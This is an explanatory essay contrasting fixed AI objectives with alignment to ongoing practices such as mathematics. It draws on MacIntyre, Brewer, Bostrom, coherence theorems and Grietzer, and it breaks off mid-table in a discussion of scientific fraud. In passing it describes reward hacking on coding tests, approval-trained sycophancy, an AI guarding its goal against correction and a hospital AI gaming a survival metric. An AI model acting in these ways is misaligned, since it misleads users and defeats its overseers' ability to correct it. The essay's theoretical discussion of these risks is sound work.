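# Aligning AI to ongoing practices instead of fixed goals

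## What a practice is and how it differs from a goal

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, gives a common definition of AI alignment: ensuring that an AI's goals, values and behaviour are consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so most current alignment research deals with behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a trivial example of misalignment, in which a model tells a user to walk to a car wash. Misalignment can also be serious, as when a model lies to achieve some further end.

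Much of the theory behind the field assumes that an AI has a goal, and asks which goal it should be. The basic tool, the utility function, comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An agent that follows one picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

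Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the number assigned to that outcome. In the usual applications, an action's value in this sum comes only from the outcomes it brings about. A terminal objective is an outcome, fixed in advance, that an agent values for its own sake and uses to judge all its actions.

Reward is a score that developers attach to a system's behaviour during training, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. People often confuse reward with a goal, but the finished system may value neither the score nor whatever the developers had in mind when they chose it. Developers can rarely measure what they want, so they score a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in, such as users' approval in place of helpfulness.

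Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, according to *Singapore Consensus 2026*, developers who train a chatbot to say things users approve of can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. In another case, an AI system exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking.

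A few philosophers and AI researchers have suggested giving an AI an activity to take part in, such as mathematics or medicine, and having it aim at good work in that activity, rather than looking for a better statement of its goal. A much older distinction helps explain why this might differ from giving the AI a goal.

### Activities that end and activities that do not

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle uses verb tenses to distinguish two kinds of doing. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and the building ends once they have. Someone who is seeing has, at the same moment, already seen. Aristotle calls the first kind *kinesis*, usually translated "movement", and his examples include losing weight, learning and being cured. He calls the second *energeia*, "actuality", which covers seeing, understanding, thinking and living well. If living well were a movement, it would have to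 stop at some point, as losing weight does. Aristotle also notes that building produces a house, whereas sight produces nothing besides the seeing.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya has revived the distinction under the names "telic" and "atelic", from *telos*, the Greek for goal or end. A telic activity aims at a final state and is complete once it reaches that state, while an atelic activity has no such state. Setiya applies the distinction to the midlife crisis. People who live from project to project keep completing, and so losing, the things that gave their lives a point. *How Schopenhauer’s Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis* recommends a better balance between projects and atelic activities, whose value people can have in the present. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* gives reading, walking, thinking about philosophy, parenting and spending time with friends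 as examples of atelic activities.

Whether an activity is telic, meaning that it aims at an endpoint, depends on what the person doing it is after. Setiya lists walking as atelic, while Aristotle counts it as a movement, and so as telic. Both can be right, because a walk to the station is complete on arrival, while a stroll ends whenever the walker has had enough. The same hour's work can also be both. A mathematician who proves a lemma has finished the lemma but not mathematics. Research and friendship are full of small projects like this, and none of them would complete the whole.

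The proposal about AI requires an activity that has standards as well as no endpoint, because the AI is meant to aim at good work. A person could endlessly try to maximise the hours they spend with friends, and would probably be a bad friend. Strolling is also endless, but there is hardly any such thing as doing it well.

### MacIntyre's definition

Most later writers on such activities use the account in *After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Homer, Aristotle, the New Testament, Benjamin Franklin and Jane Austen praise different and sometimes incompatible virtues, and MacIntyre asks whether they share a single idea of what a virtue is. His answer starts from practices, because these are where people first display virtues and learn to recognise them. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from the book, defines a practice in one long sentence with four parts.

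MacIntyre defines a practice, in part, as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity". Tic-tac-toe is too simple to count, but chess, football, farming, physics, the work of the historian, painting, music and the making of family life all do. People can cooperate in a practice and still be rivals, as when two chess players try to beat each other in a game that they and many others keep going together. The word "human" makes the definition awkward to apply to machines. MacIntyre was not writing about AI, and his definition leaves open whether a machine could be a full participant or only something that participants use.

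People who take part in a practice achieve what MacIntyre calls internal goods. His example is a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy a week for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. The child now plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat if the cheating works. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will find other reasons in the game itself, namely a particular analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity, and that a child who cheats will then be defeating only himself or herself.

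Candy is an external good, as money, rank and fame are for adults, because there are always ways to get it other than playing chess. People can get the internal goods of chess only by playing chess or a very similar game. MacIntyre calls these goods internal for two reasons. People can describe them only by talking about the game and giving examples from it, and they can recognise them only through the experience of playing, so someone without that experience is a poor judge of them. External goods also tend to be private property, so more for one person means less for others. Internal goods are shared more widely, as when J. M. W. Turner transformed the painting of the sea or W. G. Grace the art of batting in cricket, and everyone who cared about the activity gained.

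The candy resembles a training reward. A child who plays only for candy and a program that games its tests are both rewarded for a proxy, which they can achieve without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. MacIntyre doesn't explain how a learner comes to care about the game, which an engineer would want to know. He writes only "so we may hope" at that point.

The third part of the definition is that people reach the internal goods by trying to meet standards of excellence that are "appropriate to, and partially definitive of" the activity. A beginner has to accept the authority of the best standards so far and admit that their own performance falls short. Listeners who trust their first reactions, for example, will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. *Practice, Reason, and the Good* (Bernacchio and Sinnicks, 2025), an article on business ethics, gives the example of an aspiring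 basketball player who watches videos of Steph Curry and learns that a favourite way of shooting is inadequate. This differs from the standard use of a utility function, which is to take an agent's preferences as given and work out how to satisfy them, because learners in a practice also have to correct their preferences.

MacIntyre ties the virtues to a practice's internal goods, which people will not reach if they cannot be honest about their own failings, fair to colleagues or brave enough to take risks. Great violinists can still be vicious, as long as enough of the people around them are not.

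The last part of MacIntyre's definition matters most for the contrast with goals. As people pursue the standards of a practice, both their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for are "systematically extended". MacIntyre's example is the history of European portrait painting. In medieval pictures of saints, the face was an icon, and the question of whether it resembled the real St Peter did not arise. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters made resemblance the aim, down to the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth. Rembrandt then combined the two in naturalistic portraits that were also icons, of a kind nobody before him could have conceived.

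Along the way painters achieved two sorts of internal good: excellence in the work, meaning both the painter's performance and the finished picture, and the good of a life lived partly or wholly as a painter. Nobody could have specified either good at the start. If a patron in 1300 had written down the goal of portraiture and painters had pursued it with perfect efficiency, they would have produced many icons. MacIntyre concludes that "practices never have a goal or goals fixed for all time". He allows that practices can go through sequences of decline, and says that progress is rarely a straight line.

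### Why bricklaying is not a practice

In his best-known examples, MacIntyre counts architecture and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips. Difficulty and enjoyment cannot explain the distinction, because bricklaying takes years to learn and people can love it.

Later in the same text, MacIntyre says that a practice is never just a set of technical skills, even when the skills serve one purpose and people sometimes enjoy using them for their own sake. Every practice needs such skills, but its participants' idea of what the skills are for also develops. On this reading, architecture is a practice because architects argue about what a good building is and their answers change, whereas a bricklayer's wall has to be level, sound and true to a plan, and those requirements come from outside bricklaying.

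Practices are not easy to distinguish from other activities. MacIntyre later denied that teaching is a practice, calling it a set of skills "put to the service of a variety of practices", and the philosopher Joseph Dunne disagreed, as MacAllister (2023) recounts. Scholars of business have extended the term to accounting, banking, human resource management and the manufacture of medicines, among other activities that Bernacchio and Sinnicks list. Bricklaying might fairly count too when a master mason brings their own judgment to the choice of brick bonds.

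Many of the jobs people now give AI systems, such as fixing a failing test or reformatting a spreadsheet, are like bricklaying in that someone else has already decided what counts as success. An ordinary goal may work well for these jobs. Aligning AI to practices has most to offer when the work includes judging what is worth doing.

MacIntyre also came to think that the account was incomplete. The goods of a practice may need no defence among its practitioners, but an outsider can always ask why anyone should prefer them to something else. Bernacchio and Sinnicks give the example of traditional bankers, who may see the point of their internal goods while a critic replies that efficiency and economic growth require giving them up. Nothing within banking can settle that argument. In a 2007 prologue, MacIntyre conceded that practices needed a grounding in human nature. So the definition identifies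 a kind of activity without showing that any particular example deserves the effort of people or an AI.

### Aiming at a standard that nobody can yet state

If the standards of a practice are still developing, its participants cannot say exactly what those standards are, so it is hard to see how they can aim at them. The American philosopher Talbot Brewer gives the fullest answer to this puzzle in *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009).

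Brewer calls an activity dialectical if people cannot fully grasp its value at the outset and come to understand it by taking part. The main examples are friendship, conversation, philosophy and art. A student takes up philosophy because they dimly sense something good in it. Their first attempts are clumsy, but through them the student learns a little more about what philosophy has to offer, and so about what would count as doing it properly. The next attempt can then be better and teach them more. Tamar Schapiro's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Brewer on the "self-unveiling character" of such activities.

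At each stage, the student needs much less than a definition. They only need to be able to tell, often with help from more experienced people, that one version of an argument is better than another, and to let that judgement improve with use. Writers revising a draft can likewise see that the third version of a paragraph is better than the second, even though they didn't have the third in mind when they began.

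Brewer argues against what he calls the "world-making conception of agency", the view that every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about. This view is close to the one in the expected-utility formula. One of his objections is that it gets inquiry wrong. In *Talbot Brewer Responds*, Brewer (2011) argues that inquiry aims at an understanding of the world and our place in it, and that a stock of propositional knowledge can be trivial however large it grows. For example, an inquirer who set out to maximise the number of known truths could keep adding trivial ones by counting grains of sand.

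Schapiro raises a good objection to Brewer's account. If love of philosophy leads someone to want to write a paper, writing it is an ordinary end that the person can achieve or fail to achieve, and the account makes it hard to see how a desire could set such an end. Schapiro's review suggests a more modest view, on which people who love an ideal set themselves particular ends as limited ways of realising it. This seems right, and the proposal about AI loses nothing by accepting it. A mathematician has to want to prove a particular lemma by a particular route, but unlike a terminal objective, that aim stays open to revision as the mathematician's idea of good mathematics changes.

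Another objection, from *Dialectical Activity, Ritual, and Value* (Cordner, 2014), is that Brewer's account cannot adequately explain ritual, which deepens people's presence to the world and to one another. The account may therefore not cover everything people do for its own sake, but it does not need to if the aim is to explain activities like research.

Brewer and MacIntyre seem to differ on whether participants in a practice discover its standard or partly make it, and the difference matters for AI. Brewer's model is the longing for God in early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, where the object of the longing already exists and always exceeds what the seeker can comprehend. MacIntyre's painters seem closer to partly making the standard as they work. If participants discover a standard, a designer might treat it as a fixed but hidden objective and build an AI to estimate it.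 Researchers already study a version of this, called "assistance games", in which an AI has to infer a user's goals while uncertain what they are. But if participants partly make the standard, there is not yet a complete objective to estimate. *Singapore Consensus 2026* acknowledges a similar gap in work on assistance games, where nobody has settled how to define a user's true goals when preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete. Real practices probably involve both discovery and making, in proportions that are hard for participants to judge.

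### The question for AI

The choice between goals and practices is more than a matter of notation. Peli Grietzer, who borrows MacIntyre's idea for AI in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, notes that anyone can rewrite any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, as a utility function by giving a score of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all the others. An AI that did mathematics superbly would then be maximising something on paper, whatever was going on inside it.

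The dispute is about what developers should write down, train for and check when they decide what a system should do, and about what criteria the system uses to choose between actions. The question is whether developers can specify an AI's purpose as "take part well in this activity, as its standards develop" instead of "bring about this state of the world."

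## The case for fixed objectives

Defenders of fixed objectives can argue that although a practice such as medicine may have excellent standards, a machine still needs some way of ranking the outcomes of its actions to choose well between them. If developers don't supply that ranking, training will produce a substitute, which may not be one they would have chosen.

### Intelligence does not supply a goal

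The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we shouldn't rely on a very intelligent AI to work out for itself what is worth doing. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant AI could therefore devote itself to making paperclips, or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Brewer would call the sand-counter's inquiry trivial. Bostrom could agree and still expect the AI to keep counting skilfully.

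The thesis doesn't depend on any view about which goals are reasonable. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who doesn't care at all what happens on future Tuesdays and would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The hedonist may well be irrational, but could still be superb at planning. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, an AI could plan extremely well while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them.

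Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, defends a narrower version in three steps: superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist; if people can build human-level AIs, they can build them with a very broad range of goals; and the same is true of any superintelligent agents that people could build, directly or indirectly.

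*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws the lesson for designers that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. But the thesis only concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether an intelligent system needs a final goal at all. To argue that it does, defenders of fixed objectives usually turn to decision theory.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

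In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They worked from four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
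- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and some other lottery Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble on X with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y, and a gamble on Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that, for every pair of lotteries,

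$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o)$$

The left-hand side means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery X. Utilities can be measured on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the agent is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The axioms guarantee that each outcome has exactly one such percentage, and that the resulting utilities fit all the agent's other preferences.

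The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. People usually defend them with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose a travel-booking agent prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Berlin, and Berlin to Rome, and will pay €1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. Starting with a ticket to Berlin, it pays €1 to swap Berlin for Paris, €1 to swap Paris for Rome, and €1 to swap Rome for Berlin. It ends up with its original ticket and €3 less. No utility function fits these preferences, because Rome would need a higher number than Paris, Paris than Berlin, and Berlin than Rome.

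An agent can lose money this way even when no one is trying to exploit it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) imagines an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the bot wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to weigh the two consistently. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and a more consistent bot would have an advantage over it. Defenders of fixed objectives expect pressures like these to push capable AIs towards maximising expected utility.

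### From prediction to action

Another argument for objectives, this one from engineering, is that designers don't have to write a separate instruction for each situation. A chess program can consist of a search through possible moves and a short rule for scoring positions. The scoring rule affects almost every move, though nobody wrote an instruction for any particular one. A goal-directed agent turns intelligence into action in the same way, by predicting the consequences of its possible actions and picking the best.

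A programmer who wanted to build a loyal friend could write code for birthdays, illnesses and quarrels, with exceptions wherever they seemed right. But the work would grow with the number of situations, and no code would cover the first time the person lost a job. With a model of the world and a measure of how well the person's life is going, the program could work out how to respond. On this view, "loyal friend" describes some good behaviour, but a system still needs an objective to produce it.

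This argument is persuasive about prediction and planning, but less so about the need for one fixed objective. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between AI safety researchers, distinguishes a system that pursues the same goal in every context from one that can pursue goals capably but lets the context determine which goal, if any, it pursues. A loyal friend who organises a birthday party has to predict who will come and compare venues, but can forget about venues once the party is over. The chess example also compares search with hand-written rules, whereas today's language models learn from enormous numbers of examples and handle many situations that nobody wrote a rule for. It is still hard to say what would choose the friend's temporary goals, and to check that it chooses them well.

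### An objective that people can inspect

Fixed objectives have a practical advantage because people can write them down. Regulators and outside experts can argue about a written objective before anyone runs the system, and later compare the system's behaviour with it. An auditor whose only instruction is to check that an AI "takes part well in medicine" has a harder job, particularly if the standards of medicine have changed since the last audit.

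Bostrom also argues that if designers can engineer an AI that stably pursues a particular goal, people can predict something about its behaviour before it exists, even if it will be much cleverer than they are. That goal can be more subtle than "make paperclips". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI's final goals could form a rich set that includes respect for human preferences and well-being.

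An agent with a final goal also seems to have its own reason to keep that goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would almost always keep its current one. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and describes some exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it. Häggström adds that a more powerful AI might order the paperclip maximiser to change its goal. Apart from such exceptions, a competent agent should keep its goal without much help from its designers.

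### What the theorem leaves open

The money pump works on the travel agent because its preferences are circular. It is much harder to build one against an agent that has no preference between some options. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. The post calls this lack of preference a preferential gap, and such gaps violate Completeness.

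An agent with this gap could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and knows which trades are coming is safe from every money pump for Completeness, even though no utility function represents its preferences. According to the post, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume Completeness.

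Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The article lists goods that people cannot measure against each other as one of four major challenges to the theory. Practices seem to contain many such goods. For example, a mathematician may have no preference between a short, surprising proof and a long one that explains more, and may still have none if the short proof is made a line shorter.

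The theorem also does not specify what counts as an outcome. Grietzer notes that if whole histories count, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace discusses a version of this argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which a creature twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Likewise, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may just have wanted a trip to Paris. The theorem alone therefore does not show that an intelligent agent will care about end states.

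Grace accepts the logic but thinks it misses that real agents have internal parts, which can be in conflict even when the behaviour looks fine from outside. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. They look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off. An AI with conflicting preferences is under similar pressure to change, and Grace guesses that the change will usually make it more goal-directed. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans have stayed inconsistent for a very long time.

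Grace also expects an agent that becomes more consistent to end up as a less conflicted version of itself. This supports the proposal to align AI to practices. If an AI starts out caring about good mathematics, pressure towards consistency might make it better at weighing one piece of work against another, without giving it a future state of the world to bring about.

### A thermostat with two settings

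Defenders can reply that an "outcome" was never meant to include whole histories. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works out what follows if only the final state has value in itself and the agent knows exactly what each action will do.

Suppose a house-sitter can set a thermostat to 18 or 21 degrees, and the sitter's policy is always to leave it as it is. If $U$ is a utility function over final temperatures, leaving the thermostat at 18 is optimal only if $U(18) \ge U(21)$, and leaving it at 21 is optimal only if $U(21) \ge U(18)$. For the policy to be optimal from both starting temperatures under the same utility function, $U(18)$ must equal $U(21)$. The policy therefore maximises only a constant utility function, under which every policy is equally good.

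So the claim that an agent "maximises a utility function" rules out some policies if the function covers only final states, but none if earlier events can have value too. The sitter's policy is optimal again, for example, if each day the sitter leaves the thermostat alone is worth a point. The post concludes that coherence arguments apply when an agent's long-range aims outweigh its concern for what happens along the way.

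That seems right, so critics cannot dismiss every claim about maximisers as empty. But defenders have to assume that the agent cares mainly about distant states, since the theorem doesn't establish it. The house-sitter may just be keeping a promise to leave things as they were, and is not wasting anything. A mathematician refereeing a paper is in much the same position, and should report any errors in the paper without steering towards acceptance or rejection.

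*An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* points out that someone who wants to climb a mountain wants neither a helicopter ride to the top nor a false memory of the climb. Commenters on that post reply that having really climbed the mountain is also a consequence, which a person can want like any other. Consequentialism can accommodate this, but once an activity itself counts as an outcome, calling someone a maximiser no longer suggests that they would take the helicopter.

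### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

Some philosophers also deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because there was no cake to refuse on Monday and eating cake was no longer her goal by Tuesday.

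The paper distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that dropping the goal is not irrational.

One critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the critic argues, she is irrational at that very moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means to it. Other participants in the discussion with Southan trace the disagreement to how an agent judges its future. Let $V_t$ be the agent's values at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. An agent might maximise either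 of these:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

With the sum on the left, Marian judges every day by her current values, so she presses the button. With the sum on the right, she judges each day by the values she will have that day, so she would do best to give herself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan says the paper assumes neither rule, because it is about what rationality forbids, not what an agent will do.

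The critics have the better argument about ordinary expected-utility maximisers, which judge the future by their present utility function. Gallow also finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. But an AI will keep its goal for this reason only if it judges the future by its current values, and developers would have to build that in and check that it worked. If they succeeded, the AI would have the same reason to protect a mistaken objective from correction.

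### Writing the objective down

The objective therefore has to be right, and nobody knows how to write one that would be safe for a very capable AI to maximise. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligent agent a "human-respecting final goal", even for people who know how to build the intelligence. Bostrom also expects an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, to be easier to build than one with human-like values.

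Suppose a hospital's AI maximises the share of patients who are alive a year after treatment. It could raise that share by turning the sickest people away. The hospital could add a penalty for refusing patients, but the objective would still leave out pain and consent. Adding those would mean deciding in advance, for every patient, how much pain is worth a month of life. The AI would then search for whatever plan scored best, including plans that nobody at the hospital had thought of when they chose the numbers. Even if it predicted that the doctors would object to its plan, it would have no reason to change the plan unless their objections affected the score.

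## The case for practices

Doctors weigh pain against longer life by asking what good care would be for the particular patient, not by using a set number for how much pain a month of life is worth. Over a career, many of them change their minds about what good care is. Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient is the fullest attempt to turn this way of deciding into a proposal for AI. Grietzer claims that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either.

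### A puzzle about flourishing

Most people who work on alignment hope for a future in which humans flourish. Grietzer points out that flourishing consists largely of activities, such as working on mathematics, keeping up friendships and writing novels, and that people think about how to do these things well. It is hard to say what people are aiming at when they think about this.

One possible answer is that acting rationally is good in itself, whatever comes of it. A gymnast's practice would then be a kind of ritual, and it wouldn't matter if the gymnast never got better at flips. Another is that these activities are means to flourishing, but then it is hard to say what flourishing is apart from the activities. For example, if talking openly with a friend is only a means to the good of friendship, it is hard to say what that good is apart from things like talking openly.

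Grietzer's solution is that a good action is part of an ongoing activity and also advances it. A novelist revises a chapter to improve the manuscript, and revising is also part of the writing life the novelist values. Grietzer calls this way of deliberating eudaimonic rationality, from the Greek word for flourishing, and sums it up as "promote x x-ingly". For example, mathematicians promote mathematics by doing mathematics well, and a couple promote their romance by acting romantically.

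Grietzer contrasts this with consequentialism. A consequentialist agent, in Grietzer's sense, gives nearly the same utility to two complete histories of the world that differ only in whether it performs a certain action. If everything else stayed the same, it wouldn't much mind whether a true theory won acceptance through its own forged data or its own careful experiment, whereas a eudaimonic agent would mind a great deal.

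### Tao on good mathematics

Grietzer's main example comes from *What is good mathematics?* (2007) by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists 21 qualities that people praise in mathematics, including rigour, beauty, taste, usefulness and clear exposition. The list is open-ended and has no obvious ranking. A field that pursues one or two of the qualities at the expense of the others can stagnate. But Tao notices that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with many of the others, and he offers the "tentative conjecture" that they are all aspects of a single notion of quality.

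Tao illustrates this with the history of Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns arithmetic progressions, or sequences of numbers with equal gaps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Let $A$ be a set of positive whole numbers that takes up more than a negligible share of them, in the sense that

$$\limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac{|A\cap\{1,\dots,N\}|}{N}>0$$

The theorem states that $A$ must contain arithmetic progressions of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it in 1936, and Klaus Roth proved the case of length three in 1953. Endre Szemerédi's full proof, published in 1975, was so intricate that few people could follow it easily. But it included a way of approximating enormous networks by simple models, which mathematicians later used for many unrelated problems.

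Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof by translating the question into one about systems that change over time. That method led to new theorems, some of which had no other known proof when Tao was writing. Timothy Gowers returned to Roth's approach and got much better numerical estimates. Ben Green and Tao later used several of these lines of work to show that the prime numbers contain arbitrarily long progressions, although the primes are too sparse for Szemerédi's theorem to cover them. They also used a construction from a paper whose authors had retracted it over an unrelated error.

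Tao concludes that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story that goes on to generate more good mathematics. It is hard to predict which work will do this, but mathematicians seem to have an "undefinable sense" that something is worth pursuing. Grietzer draws five conditions from this account:

- A. Excellence is a property of particular pieces of mathematical activity.
- B. A piece of work is excellent partly because it builds on excellent work from the past.
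- C. It is also excellent partly because it reliably tends to bring about excellent future work that builds on it.
- D. Excellent work typically has other qualities that are easier to judge one at a time, such as elegant proofs, clear exposition and strong theorems.
- E. In a given field at a given moment, excellence goes with some of these qualities more than with others, and predictably so.

Grietzer doesn't offer these as a full definition. A healthy tiger tends to stay healthy because its body maintains itself, and an animal without that tendency wouldn't count as healthy. But healthy humans have the same tendency, so although it is essential to health, it can't fully define what makes a tiger healthy as opposed to a human.

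### The material efficacy condition

Conditions B and C explain excellent work by its relation to other excellent work, and a description like that might fit nothing at all. Grietzer therefore adds a requirement about how the world works, the material efficacy condition. Let $M$ be the set of mathematical actions open to someone, $x(a)$ the excellence of action $a$, and $F(a)$ the total excellence of future mathematics that they can expect if they do $a$. In symbols, the condition is roughly

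$$\underset{a\in M}{\arg\max}\;x(a)\;\approx\;\underset{a\in M}{\arg\max}\;F(a)$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the action with the highest score. In ordinary circumstances, then, the most excellent thing a mathematician can do in mathematics is also about the best mathematical way to promote excellent mathematics. If no quality $x$ satisfies both this and the five conditions, Grietzer thinks "mathematical excellence" doesn't refer to anything.

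When the condition holds, "do excellent mathematics" and "bring about as much excellent mathematics as you can, by mathematical means" lead to nearly the same actions. Grietzer allows for odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised to give $100 billion to mathematical research once the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would be the most useful mathematics Lurie could do, but far from the most excellent.

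Szemerédi's proof seems to meet the condition. It was a major achievement by the standards of its time, and it gave other mathematicians tools and questions that led to more achievements. Tao's essay also describes imaginary fields that would fail. In one, mathematicians revere the classical results and keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of them, but never produce anything new. Each proof is good by the field's own standard, but the work doesn't lead to other kinds of good mathematics, and young mathematicians may eventually stop joining. A fishing fleet that judged its crews only by the size of their catch would fail more quickly, because its largest catches would deplete the fish it depends on.

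### Usefulness as evidence

Grietzer also thinks people with eudaimonic rationality examine their values differently from consequentialists. Suppose someone who values freedom learns that it reliably makes people more comfortable, mentally healthier and longer-lived. A consequentialist will typically suspect double counting. Perhaps only comfort, health and long life matter, and freedom seemed valuable because it leads to them. Grietzer takes the same finding as evidence that freedom is a real value, because it unifies so many other things people care about.

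People often cite the benefits of a practice that they also value for its own sake. Defenders of research in quantum physics, for example, often mention the technology that came out of it, but few of them mean that the research would have been worthless without that technology. If they refused to mention any benefits, their claim that the research has value in itself would sound dogmatic. But if a benefit always showed that something was merely a means, mentioning one would refute that claim. Truth and sound reasoning would also count as mere means, since they are about the most useful things people have.

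Causal links can't be enough, however. Money also promotes comfort, health and long life, and it helps people make more money, but hardly anyone concludes that money is valuable for its own sake. Grietzer, who sees part of the problem, suggests in a footnote that values might support one another somewhat as web pages do in PageRank, the Google algorithm that ranks a page higher when highly ranked pages link to it. Grietzer adds that values are probably also linked when people need one to understand another. That would help to exclude money, because anyone can explain health without mentioning money, whereas it is hard to explain what a good proof is without talking about mathematical understanding.

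### Influence through good work

People who love a practice usually have opinions about how it should develop. Grietzer argues that in a healthy practice, they try to influence it mainly by offering work they believe is good, which others can take up or ignore. For example, a scientist who is sure of a theory publishes evidence for it and doesn't bribe the referees. Grietzer calls this restriction a filter. The future of the practice doesn't depend on any one person's theory of what would be best, because its members choose among many attempts.

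Grietzer supports this with Liam Kofi Bright's *On fraud* (2016), a paper on why scientists publish results they know to be false. Many sociologists blame the desire for credit, and some reformers want scientists to care more about truth instead. Bright tests the idea with a mathematical model in which several scholars study one question, such as whether raising the minimum wage increases unemployment. Each scholar gets a private result, which may be misleading, and then publishes an answer, which may be a lie. The community adopts whichever answer wins a vote among the published ones. Credit-seekers want the community to adopt the answer they published, while truth-seekers want it to adopt the true answer, whoever published it.

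Suppose Ines is one of three scholars who settle a question by majority. Her study came out "yes", but she suspects that her data are unusual and that the true answer is "no". She expects her two colleagues to disagree with each other, so her paper will decide the result. She can expect the following payoffs, where $\varepsilon$ is a small penalty for the risk of getting caught.

| Ines's motive | Publishes "yes", her real result | Publishes "no", a false result |
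|---|---|---|
| Credit | $1$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |
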